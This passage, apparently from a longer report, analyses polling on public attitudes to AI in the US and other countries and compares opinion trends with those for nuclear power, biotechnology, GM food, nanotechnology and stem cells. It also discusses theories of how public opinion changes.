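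The age pattern has changed since 2015, when 33% of people under 35 and 47% of people aged 55 and over told Monmouth that AI would do more harm than good. Concern about jobs is a plausible reason. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026 the share of under-30s who thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. These answers changed at the same time as overall opinion of AI, so they can't show which came first.

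### The parties changed places

In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). By June 2025 the shares were 50% and 51%. In Pew's June 2026 survey, as reported by Roser, they were 49% and 56%. Democrats had become the more concerned party, while the national figure stayed within 2 points.

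The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025 can explain only part of the partisan shift in views of AI. That spring, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) charts the reversal in confidence that followed. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", which is a clear elite cue. But Democrats' concern had already risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Biden was president.

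Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes the parties similarly trading places on another question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, though overall confidence had barely changed. The survey used a nonrandom online sample, so the exact levels are uncertain, but two unrelated surveys are unlikely to have found the same reversal by chance.

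The party gap varies with how strong an answer the pollster counts. It was 7 points in Pew's June survey and 16 in the ABC News poll, where 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. In Quinnipiac's March poll, it was 11 points counting people who were very or somewhat concerned and 21 counting only the "very concerned." YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious" that September. Most people in both parties are worried, and Democrats are more often very worried. Pew's broader definition of the parties also tends to narrow the gap.

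Democrats and Republicans are closer on AI regulation than on most subjects. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The researchers also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points. Naming two rival politicians in a question brings out party loyalty, so the ranking of the eight areas is more informative than the size of any gap.

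### More use and more worry

Americans have taken up AI quickly, but their opinion of it has worsened. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in summer 2024, although the question had changed slightly. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44% in three years. Between Quinnipiac's April 2025 and March 2026 polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting more harm than good from it rose from 44% to 55%.

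Worry about AI does not seem to be limited to people who don't use it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about it, almost the same as the 50% among all adults.

People who feel well informed about AI are both more concerned and more excited about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned and 44% were excited, compared with 31% and 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. These self-ratings may be a poor measure of what people actually know. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but daily users correctly judged only 49% of twelve factual statements on average, about the same as everyone else.

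Unlike GM food and nanotechnology, AI offers many people a benefit they can see. Gottfried and colleagues report that 30% of adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say they hurt it. This benefit improves people's view of AI, but mainly their view of what it does for them. In the ABC News poll, 50% called AI good for them personally and 42% called it good for society. As with mobile phones, use can keep rising without worry falling.

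### Jobs

Job loss is the most widely shared of the long-standing worries about AI, and this worry was widespread before chatbots existed. In Monmouth polls, 72% of Americans in 2015 and 73% in 2023 said that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Other poll series show a rise since then.

| Question | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of jobs in the next ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
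| Pew: fewer jobs in the next twenty years | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: fewer job opportunities | 56% (2025) | 70% (2026) |
| Napolitan: concerned about AI taking American workers' jobs | 68% (June 2023), 70% (July 2025) | 77% (December 2025) |

All four series rose, including Napolitan's between 2023 and July 2025, when its respondents were becoming friendlier to AI in general. People can evidently think AI is good for the country and still fear for jobs. The levels are harder to compare because Quinnipiac let people answer that AI would not make much difference, as 24% did in 2025, while Monmouth offered only "help" and "hurt". That probably explains why Quinnipiac's first figure is so far below Monmouth's.

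Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier and 24% in May 2023. The figure was 41% in the Annenberg survey, but its question also covered reduced hours.

Generation Z was the most pessimistic about the labour market in Quinnipiac's poll, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest generation, most of whom have retired.

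### Human extinction

No pollster has published a later reading on Monmouth's extinction question, where the figure rose from 44% to 55%. Two polls from autumn 2026 asked about the subject in other ways and got very different results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September release with the same name as the one from March, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the ABC News poll in October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

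The two results are compatible. A person who thinks extinction unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it because the stakes are so great, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to say yes. The question measured concern and did not cover how likely people thought extinction was, though Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. The October question came closer to asking for a probability. On that question, extinction ranked below the other risks ABC News reported, well behind the hacking of secure computer systems (73%) and the loss of many jobs (65%).

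Most people who fear serious harm from AI worry more about people misusing it than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents (programs that act on their own) harming humanity. Views also differed by party. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

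### After the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, resignations at AI laboratories and warnings about rogue AI agents drew wide attention. Polls taken since then show high levels of worry but little sign of a jump like the one in 2023.

The only close comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked its question about day-to-day life in both March and September. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, a change well within the margin of error. This is a limited test of whether a warning about runaway AI changes opinion, because such a warning has little bearing on whether a chatbot will be useful at home. The question about human survival would have been a better test, but the September release gives no earlier figure for it.

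Views on the pace of development also look unchanged. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In Pew's February survey, 63% said it was advancing too quickly. The pollsters and wording differ, so this comparison could miss a change of a few points. YouGov's September article describes concerns as "rising quickly", which may reflect a shift in how serious people think the risks are. Pew's latest published data on concern and excitement are from June, before the warnings.

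Americans already had clear preferences about what to do, and they still do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which covers the same Associated Press poll, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Given several options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Opposition to new data centres is also widespread.

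### How much people think about AI

A poll about AI makes people think about AI, so it can't show how much the subject is on their minds otherwise. The available data measure awareness instead. The share of Americans who had heard the term "artificial intelligence" was 70% in 2015 and 91% in 2023. In early 2026, 78% told Annenberg they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

Awareness of AI is only a loose guide to how much people care about it. Someone may hear about AI every day and still care more about rent. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI did not grow between 2025 (47%) and 2026 (45%). When Annenberg asked people to compare Harris and Trump on eight policy areas, 24% said the two would have done about the same on AI regulation, the largest share for any area. This may be a sign that AI was not yet a leading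 political issue. Pollsters would learn more by asking an open question about the country's most important problem.

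## Artificial intelligence in other countries

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023 and have stayed worried. People in most other countries also grew more nervous that year, but in much of Asia and Latin America they are excited about AI as well.

### Five waves of the Ipsos AI Monitor

The best international record is the AI Monitor, a survey that the research company Ipsos has run five times. For the first wave, in November and December 2021, it surveyed 19,504 adults online in 28 countries (Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence", including that they "make me nervous". In 2023 Ipsos added the statement that they "make me excited". Respondents can agree with both.

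| Average across countries | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Excited | not asked | 54% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| More benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 56% | |

The list of countries changes from wave to wave, so shifts of a point or two mean little. But the jump after the first wave also appears in the 24 countries surveyed both times, where Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) puts the average rise in nervousness at 12 points. Nervousness rose by 24 points in Italy, 20 in France and 15 in Britain, but by only 3 in Japan and 1 in South Africa. ChatGPT appeared between the two waves, and Ipsos attributes the rise to it. Like the American polls, the survey can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the warnings that followed. But a rise in so many countries at once can't be due to American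 politics alone.

Although people became more negative about AI in some respects, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose between late 2021 and 2025 in 19 of the 25 countries with figures for both years, including by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. Many people evidently came to see AI as both more useful and more unsettling.

Stanford HAI's yearly review, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), overstates this growth in optimism. It gives the 2025 average for "more benefits than drawbacks" as 59%, up 4 points in a year, whereas Ipsos (2025) gives 56%, up 1 point. Stanford's data include China, which Ipsos left out of its report, but adding one country can't raise a 30-country average by 3 points. The trend may also have reversed since. Ipsos (2026) found that people were less likely than in 2025 to see more benefits than drawbacks in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed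 in both years.

The near-even split of 2026, with 51% excited and 50% nervous, conceals large differences between regions.

| Region, 2026 | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Outside North America, people in different regions are about equally nervous about AI but differ in how excited they are about it. A much smaller share of people look forward to it in Europe than in Asia.

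Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) says that attitudes have not shifted much since the jump in 2023. That is true of the averages but less true of individual countries.

### Where opinion rose and where it fell

| Country | Nervous, 2021 | Nervous, 2023 | Nervous, 2025 | Excited, 2023 | Excited, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 50% | 65% | 61% | 42% | 37% |
| France | 32% | 52% | 50% | 36% | 40% |
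| Germany | 37% | 46% | 46% | 43% | 45% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 29% | 51% | 46% |
| South Korea | 32% | 44% | 40% | 76% | 69% |
| Indonesia | | 48% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Malaysia | 48% | 55% | 55% | 74% | 77% |
| Brazil | 35% | 51% | 46% | 66% | 57% |
| Chile | 36% | 54% | 60% | 51% | 53% |
| Mexico | 38% | 48% | 54% | 74% | 65% |

Ipsos surveys about 2,000 people in Japan, 1,000 each in Britain, France, Germany and Brazil, and 500 in each of the other countries in the table. It gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way for a sample of 500, so a change between two such samples is unlikely to be due to chance only if it reaches about 7 points. Indonesia's growing enthusiasm may therefore be due to chance. The 9-point falls in excitement in Mexico and Brazil are probably real, and so is the rise in nervousness in Chile, where people went from being less nervous than average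 to more nervous than average.

Britons have cooled on AI the most recently. In 2026, 62% were nervous about it and 29% were excited, with excitement down 8 points from a year earlier (Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026)). Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype, and notes that the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. But that share was also 38% in late 2021, so the fall has reversed the rise that followed ChatGPT's release. Nervousness is still 12 points higher than in late 2021.

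The Japanese have been the least nervous in each of the first four waves, though their nervousness has risen slightly each time. They are not especially excited either.

AI has also become a more prominent worry. In June 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media (2026)).

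### People who are not online

Online surveys miss people who are offline, who make up a large part of the population in poorer countries. Ipsos warns that its samples in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand, Turkey and a few other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. In India it interviewed most respondents face to face in 2025, but only in towns and cities. Of the twelve countries most excited about AI that year, only South Korea had a sample that Ipsos considers representative of adults under 75.

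These samples over-represent people who tend to like AI. In the first wave, averaged across countries, 59% of the most educated respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of the least educated. If that 14-point gap is typical, a skewed sample could explain some, but not most, of the difference between Indonesia (85%) and Canada (40%) in 2025.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) provides a check on online surveys, because its surveys in 25 countries did not require people to be online. In spring 2025, interviewers telephoned people in most of the richer countries and visited them in ten others, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Mexico. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country,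 yet that same spring 80% of Ipsos' Indonesian respondents said AI products excited them. Much of that gap comes from the questions, since a person who feels both emotions counts as excited in the Ipsos survey but as equally concerned and excited in Pew's.

In the Ipsos survey, Brazilians were 18 points less nervous about AI than Americans. But in Pew Research Center (2025), 48% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, almost the same as the 50% of Americans. Brazil's apparent calm may therefore largely reflect which people Ipsos reaches. The calm in Mexico and South Korea is better supported, since only 35% of Mexicans and 16% of South Koreans in the Pew data were mainly concerned. South Korea's share was the lowest of all 25 countries.

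The two kinds of sample differed widely in India. Two-thirds of Ipsos' Indian respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 14% of Indians told Pew they had heard a lot about it.

### Europe since 2012

Europeans were becoming less positive about robots long before ChatGPT. The share of Eurobarometer respondents with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014, and it fell in every country except Malta (Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*). More people had encountered robots by 2014, and those with the most experience of robots liked them best. That greater familiarity should have raised approval, so something else must have outweighed it. By the 2017 survey, Europeans had become more cautious still, especially about robots at work.

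The latest Eurobarometer wave, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (February 2025), found that positive views of the newest digital technologies had declined over seven years, though most people still held them. More than 60% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, and over 70% thought they improved productivity, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The 60% figure can't be added to the series that began at 70%, because the earlier question was about robots in general.

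The share of Europeans who expected AI and robots to destroy jobs fell over five years from 72% to 66% in the latest survey (Euronews, 2025), though general approval also slipped. In American polls, the share expecting job losses has risen since 2024. Europeans' acceptance of AI also depended on its use. Two-thirds accepted it for keeping workers safe, but only 16% accepted it for firing people automatically.

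### The British government's tracker

The British government has run a survey of attitudes to data and AI. For the third wave, its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed about 4,000 people, plus 200 adults with little or no access to digital services (Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI*). People increasingly saw how data could benefit society but remained anxious about AI. The fourth wave, which appears to be the latest, came out in December 2024 and had more than 5,000 respondents. Trendall's *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (2024) reported its conclusion that perceptions of AI were "dominated by concerns", although people were split on whether AI's overall impact would be good or bad.

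The government department responsible has since started a broader Public Engagement Survey, which people can answer on paper. Its first results (DSIT, 2026) cover November 2025 to March 2026, and there are no earlier results to compare them with. The Ipsos series is the better guide to how British opinion has changed since 2024.

### Why countries differ

Income is the oldest explanation for differences between countries. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) reported the pattern in the survey's first wave, and it held in 2025, when the nine least excited countries were all rich. But South Korea and Singapore are also rich, and both were among the six most excited. Wealth in itself doesn't make a person wary of AI, since the pattern reverses within countries. In the first wave, 57% of people with high household incomes saw more benefits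 than drawbacks, compared with 50% of those with low incomes.

Ipsos also considered whether older populations are more nervous and found that median age did not explain the differences.

Its preferred explanation in 2025 was economic hope, because the countries most excited about AI were generally those where most people expected it to help the economy. Only 18% of Britons expected that in 2026. The data support the link, but the explanation is close to circular, since people who like AI are likely to say it will help the economy. None of these surveys compares opinion with each country's actual economic growth.

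The explanation based on trust in government has better data behind it, but the data support only half of it. Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and suggested that low trust in the United States (31%) could account for some of the nervousness there. Across the 30 countries in its data, trust has a correlation of about 0.7 with excitement but almost exactly zero with nervousness. Japan had nearly as little trust as the United States (32%) and was the least nervous country. People in some countries may be readier to agree with any statement they are shown, but that habit should also have produced a correlation between trust and nervousness.

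Pew also found this link among individuals, as people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally trust their own country more to regulate it. In many countries, that trust also depends on whether people support the governing parties. Trust may make people more enthusiastic about AI, or both may reflect satisfaction with how the country is run, and a single round of interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

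Another theory is that chatbots threaten office work, which is more common in rich countries. The surveys don't compare opinion with the kinds of jobs people do in each country, so they can't test this directly. Workers' expectations about their own jobs are evidence against it. In 2023, workers in Southeast Asia were the most likely to think AI would change or replace their jobs, and workers in Northern Europe were the least likely. In 2026, 22% of British workers expected AI to replace them within five years, compared with an average of 35%. But 56% of Britons expected AI to make the country's job market worse, so concern about other people's jobs may still affect opinion.

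The evidence is thinnest for the idea that some nations distrust new technology in general, and what there is counts against it. Germans were far less optimistic than Britons about biotechnology in 2010, with an index of 12 against 50, but in 2025 they were more excited than Britons about AI (45% against 37%) and much less nervous (46% against 61%). If Germans distrusted new technology in general, they should have been warier than Britons of both, though two countries are a small test.

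These explanations also leave out language. In 2025, between 61% and 67% of respondents were nervous about AI in five mostly English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, Ireland, the United States and Britain), and India was the only other country in that range. Trust in government can't explain this, since Ireland and Australia were not far below average on it. People in these countries share much of their news and entertainment, including American coverage of AI, which might spread the same worries, but nobody has tested this with the Ipsos data.

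## Whether the technologies followed a common path

Regular surveys about AI began too recently to show where opinion of it will settle. If opinion of the older technologies had gone through the same stages, a forecaster could work out which stage AI has reached and what comes next. The table compares answers to one repeated question on each technology, plus a second on nuclear power, asked in Japan, and one on biotechnology as a whole.

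The third column gives the largest change within any ten years. A dash means no comparable reading exists. The biotechnology row is an index averaged over the twelve countries surveyed since 1991, and the GM food row averages fourteen countries and leaves out "don't know" answers. The AI row counts worried people, whereas the others count people with a favourable view.

| Question | First reading | Largest change | About ten years after that | Latest reading | Did parties divide? |
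|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US: favour its use (Gallup) | 57% (1994) | 62% to 44%, 2010–2016 | 61% (2025) | 61% (2025) | Yes, by 28 points |
| Nuclear power, Japan: restart reactors (Asahi) | about 30% (2013) | about 30% to 51%, 2021–2023 | – | 51% (2026) | – |
| Biotechnology, Europe: index of optimism (European Commission) | 54 (1991) | 54 to 22, 1991–1999 | 43 (2010) | 43 (2010) | – |
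| GM food, Europe: should be encouraged (European Commission) | 51% (1996) | 51% to 32%, 1996–2005 | – | 28% (2010) | – |
| Nanotechnology, US: more benefit than harm (General Social Survey) | 40% (2006) | 37% to 50%, 2010–2016 | – | 50% (2016) | No strong sign |
| Embryonic stem cells, US: morally acceptable (Gallup) | 52% (2002) | 52% to 64%, 2002–2007 | 66% (2018) | 59% (2026) | Yes, by 27 points |
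| AI, US: more concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% (2021) | 37% to 52%, 2021–2023 | – | 52% (2026) | By 7 points, after changing places |

Only three of these series cover about ten years after their largest change, and they followed different paths over that time. American support for nuclear power regained nearly everything it had lost, European optimism about biotechnology regained about two-thirds, and stem cell research kept the approval it had gained.

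### Published accounts of a regular path

The best-known account comes from the American economist Anthony Downs, who described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reproduces much of his essay. At first, some experts are alarmed by a problem that the public hasn't noticed. Then a dramatic event frightens people, who also feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly. They gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and take benefits away from millions of people. Some become discouraged, some avoid the subject and others get bored, while a newer issue attracts attention. Finally the problem enters a long period of reduced attention in which interest occasionally revives. Attention stays higher on average than before the alarm, and the institutions set up during the alarm usually survive.

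Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do generally harm a minority, usually under 15% of the population, and result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also lack exciting qualities, or have lost them. AI seems to meet the second condition, since about half of American adults use chatbots, but not the third, since it still produces exciting news.

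Downs's cycle describes public attention to an issue, not approval of it. Nanotechnology never got past the first stage, but GM food in Europe may have reached the last. Only a quarter of Europeans named GM ingredients as a concern in 2025, and the labelling rules from the years of controversy remain. However, no survey measured attention to GM food in the same way from the 1990s onward, so it is hard to test whether GM food followed the cycle.

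*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a cycle that restarts with each new technology. As a technology spreads, people begin to worry about it, especially about its effects on children. Politicians benefit from showing concern and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they can guide policy, a newer technology becomes the focus of worry.

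Orben's examples include novels, radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. In 1941 an American paediatrician compared children's appetite for radio and film crime dramas to a chronic alcoholic's drinking, but today many parents would be glad if their children listened to radio dramas. Orben argues that research did not calm people in any of these cases, and that society simply moved on.

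These examples are all media that children use in their spare time. The evidence is mostly articles and books from each period, not repeated polls, so it shows that some people were alarmed, but not how many or when they stopped. Fears that now look silly are also easy to remember as "panics", which favours cases in which the worry faded.

The European Commission's 2010 report on biotechnology mentions two more general ideas. One is habituation, in which people come to take a new technology for granted and stop being excited by it. The other is that people in rich countries become steadily more critical of science and technology. According to the report, the evidence for such long-term changes in values is not overwhelming. The biotechnology index doesn't support a steady decline either, since it fell until 1999 and then rose for six years.

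### Testing the paths

Alarm about a new technology fades with familiarity in some cases but not in others. Australian approval of IVF rose from 77% in 1981 to an average of 86% in 2000 and 2001, when IVF babies were no longer a novelty. European support for GM food fell over fourteen years. Americans also grew more worried about GM crops, although they were eating GM ingredients throughout. In the United States, worry about AI has stayed high since 2023, while the share of adults using ChatGPT has more than doubled.

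Support for nuclear power fell sharply in much of Europe after Chernobyl, then slowly recovered. American opinion did not follow this path after Fukushima. In Gallup's polling (2023), 57% were in favour on 3–6 March 2011, just before the accident, and 57% again a year later, although the share strongly in favour had slipped from 27% to 23%. None of the other technologies had a comparable accident, so a fall and recovery after an accident can't be the path common to all of them. Some of the largest changes for the other technologies were as big as the changes for nuclear power.

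Early views of stem cells hardened somewhat, and approval has stayed within a narrow range since 2005. GM food is a weaker example of hardening, because support kept falling in most of the older EU countries and went up and down in Britain. Worry about AI has moved in opposite directions among younger and older adults since 2023, so the steady national figure is not good evidence of hardening.

Democrats and Republicans split over stem cells during an election campaign and have remained divided. Their division over nuclear power is older and has fluctuated more. According to Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade*, support peaked in both parties in 2009, at 76% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. That 22-point gap compares with 16 points in 2023 and 28 in 2025. On AI, the parties swapped positions within three years, and on nanotechnology they had little to disagree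 about.

Most people never formed a firm opinion of nanotechnology, and so far the same is true of genome editing in food. This path is the least likely for AI, which most Americans have heard a good deal about.

Each candidate path therefore fits at least one technology, but none fits all five. None fits every country either, as GM food and nuclear power show. With so few cases, a stage model that seems to match AI's first few years deserves little trust.

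### Series that move together

Opinions of different technologies sometimes change at the same time, which suggests that some of the change has little to do with any particular technology. The National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology* reports the share of Americans who consider various things very or extremely dangerous to the environment. The share rose from 40% in 1993 to 56% in 2018 for nuclear power stations, and from 21% in 2000 to 39% in 2018 for modifying the genes of crops. The shares for pollution and global warming also rose. The Foundation infers that people were partly expressing a general level of concern about risks linked to science.

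The Foundation advises caution because the questions, written for an international survey, are unusual. The figures up to 2000 also come from one survey and those since 2010 from another, which may account for some of the rise. But the change of survey would not easily explain why the series also rise and fall together within each period.

The European surveys show the same pattern, though not for every technology. Between 2005 and 2010, optimism about biotechnology, nanotechnology and computers fell, while optimism about solar, wind and nuclear energy rose. The European Commission calls the rise the "Copenhagen effect", after the climate conference, and suggests that news about global warming made low-carbon energy more attractive. People seem to have judged technologies in groups, with nuclear power benefiting from being grouped with solar and wind.

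*Conditional Values* (2026), which reports provisional survey results from 24 countries, finds that optimism about science and technology is the most consistent predictor of whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity. It concludes that no universal model of adoption can show how receptive a public is. One round of interviews can't show how views change over time, but the result suggests that countries start with different attitudes toward AI.

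### How much opinion usually moves

Even if the direction of change is hard to predict, its usual size may be useful. This is the average difference between consecutive readings, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall.

In Britain the index of optimism about biotechnology was 53, 47, 26, 5, 17, 50 and 50 in the seven surveys from 1991 to 2010. It changed by an average of about 16 points between consecutive surveys, up or down. But it ended only 3 points below where it started, so someone who compared only the first and last surveys would think that British opinion had barely moved.

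Twelve countries took part in all seven surveys, which gives 72 changes between consecutive surveys. The average change was 13.9 index points. Half were 11 points or less, but 20 exceeded 20 points, and the largest was a 55-point fall in Greece between 1996 and 1999. The average change was 6 points in Spain and 28.5 in Greece. With roughly 1,000 interviews per country, sampling error alone would produce an average change of about 3 or 4 points, so most of the movement was not chance.

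The same method can be applied to the four pairs of surveys that are 9 to 11 years apart (1991 and 2002, 1993 and 2002, 1996 and 2005, 1999 and 2010), which gives 48 changes across the twelve countries. Britain's changes are −36, −30, +24 and +45 points, an average absolute change of about 34 points. The average across all twelve countries is 18.5 points.

| Series | Average change from one survey to the next | Average change over about ten years |
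|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology, twelve European countries, 1991–2010 | 13.9 index points | 18.5 index points |
| Nuclear power, United States, Gallup, 1994–2025 | 4.5 percentage points | 6.9 percentage points |
| AI, United States, Pew, 2021–2026 | 3.8 percentage points | – |

The first row uses a different unit from the other two. The index, like Napolitan's net score on AI, counts each change of sides twice. If 5% of people change sides, the index moves by 10 points, while Gallup's figure for support moves by 5. A larger number in the first row therefore does not by itself mean that more people changed their minds.

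The nuclear figures come from Gallup's 17 readings, which are about two years apart on average. The ten-year figure uses the eight pairs of readings exactly ten years apart. Support changed by as little as 1 point (1994 to 2004) and as much as 12 points (2006 to 2016) between paired readings. Support can also fall and recover within ten years, as it did when it went from 57% in 1994 to 46% in 2001 and back to 56% in 2004.

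In both long series, ten-year changes were about one and a half times as large as changes between successive surveys. If each change had been independent of the one before, changes would have grown with the square root of time, from 4.5 points to about 10 over a decade in Gallup's series and from 13.9 index points to about 25 in the other. Part of the shortfall arises because sampling error adds to every short-term change but does not build up over the years. The rest suggests that opinion tended to reverse some of its earlier movement.

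Bisconti's nuclear series, which was the industry's own, is longer than Gallup's and moved mostly in one direction. World Nuclear News' *US public support for nuclear at record high* gives its first reading as 49% in favour in 1983, and Bisconti (2026) found 77%. That rise of 28 points in 43 years averages about 6.5 points per decade, which is close to the average size of Gallup's ten-year changes, though Gallup's went both ways.

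The average is least helpful for AI. The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited changed by +1, +14, −1, −1 and +2 points. Without the 2023 jump, the average change would be about 1 point instead of 3.8. The question first asked in 1987 covers a much longer period but has only three readings. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good changed by 3 points and then 1, while the share expecting more good fell by 9 points and then 2.

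### Technologies that nobody disputed

Researchers survey a technology repeatedly when people are arguing about it, or when officials fear they soon will be. Averages from these repeated surveys therefore probably overstate how much public opinion of a typical new technology changes.

The European biotechnology surveys also covered less controversial technologies, mainly for comparison. The index for computers and information technology stayed near 80 from 1991 until 2005, and the 2010 answers give 69. The index for solar energy rose to 86 and that for wind energy to 85. Averaged over the twelve countries, the biotechnology index changed by about 12 points between surveys. Even if the index for computers had changed by 5 points each time, probably an overestimate, the average change for the two technologies would be about 8.5 points.

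Including these technologies also adds a path in which people approve from the start and no controversy follows. In 2010, more Europeans were optimistic than pessimistic about each of the eight technologies on the list except nuclear energy. The European Commission warns that the eight do not represent all technology and that each could provoke strong feelings. Ordinary inventions would probably cause even less controversy, but few pollsters would fund a survey about them.

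British views of risks and benefits vary widely by technology. Ipsos' *The application of science* reports that in 2025, 80% of people who felt at least slightly informed about vaccination thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and 6% thought the opposite. Among those who felt at least slightly informed about AI, the figures were 33% and 36%. The share of people who agreed that science and technology in general develop too fast for government to control them properly was 42% in 2025, about the same as in every survey since 2000.

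Approval of an uncontroversial technology can weaken. Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether the country should put more emphasis on various energy sources. The share wanting more emphasis on solar power fell from 80% in 2019 to 66% in 2026, while the share for nuclear power rose from 32% to 46%. From 2013 on, both shares changed by a little under 5 points on average from one survey to the next. In 2026, 88% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans wanted more emphasis on solar power, a far wider gap than on nuclear power (41% and 50%). Some of the fall may come from people who think the country already has enough solar power, but the share wanting less emphasis also rose, from 7% to 16%.

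The starting date of a series can also mislead. The *Asahi* question on restarting reactors began after the Fukushima accident, so it could record the recovery but not the fall. Bisconti's series began in 1983, after American opinion had turned against nuclear power. Pew's AI question, by contrast, began a year before ChatGPT and recorded the jump in worry.

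## What causes opinion to change

Public opinion of the five technologies did not follow a common path, so forecasters need to know what changes it. Researchers have proposed several causes, and their evidence comes mainly from experiments and repeated polls. Experiments can prove that a piece of information changes people's answers, but they usually measure the effect only a few minutes later. Polls record changes that lasted for years but seldom show what caused them.

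### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to judge thirty activities and technologies, from nuclear power to swimming. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Some rated each item's benefit to society, and the others rated the risk of dying from it. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and scored it on nine seven-point scales, such as how new it is, how well science understands it and how much people dread it.

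Two dimensions, which psychologists now call dread and "unknown", accounted for most of the variation in the nine scales. This suggests one way for opinion to change. As people get used to a technology and scientists learn more about it, it should become less "unknown" and perhaps less frightening.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study in August 2013 with the same thirty items and nearly the same instructions. They recruited 75 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The ranking of the risks had barely changed in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. Nuclear power, which came first in 1978, came second to handguns.

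Other judgements moved more. The table gives averages across all thirty items.

| Judgement | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk should be lower | 50% | 26% |
| Risk is acceptable as it is | 40% | 66% |
| Exposed people know the risk (1 = precisely, 7 = not at all) | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Age of the risk (1 = new, 7 = old) | 4.41 | 5.33 |
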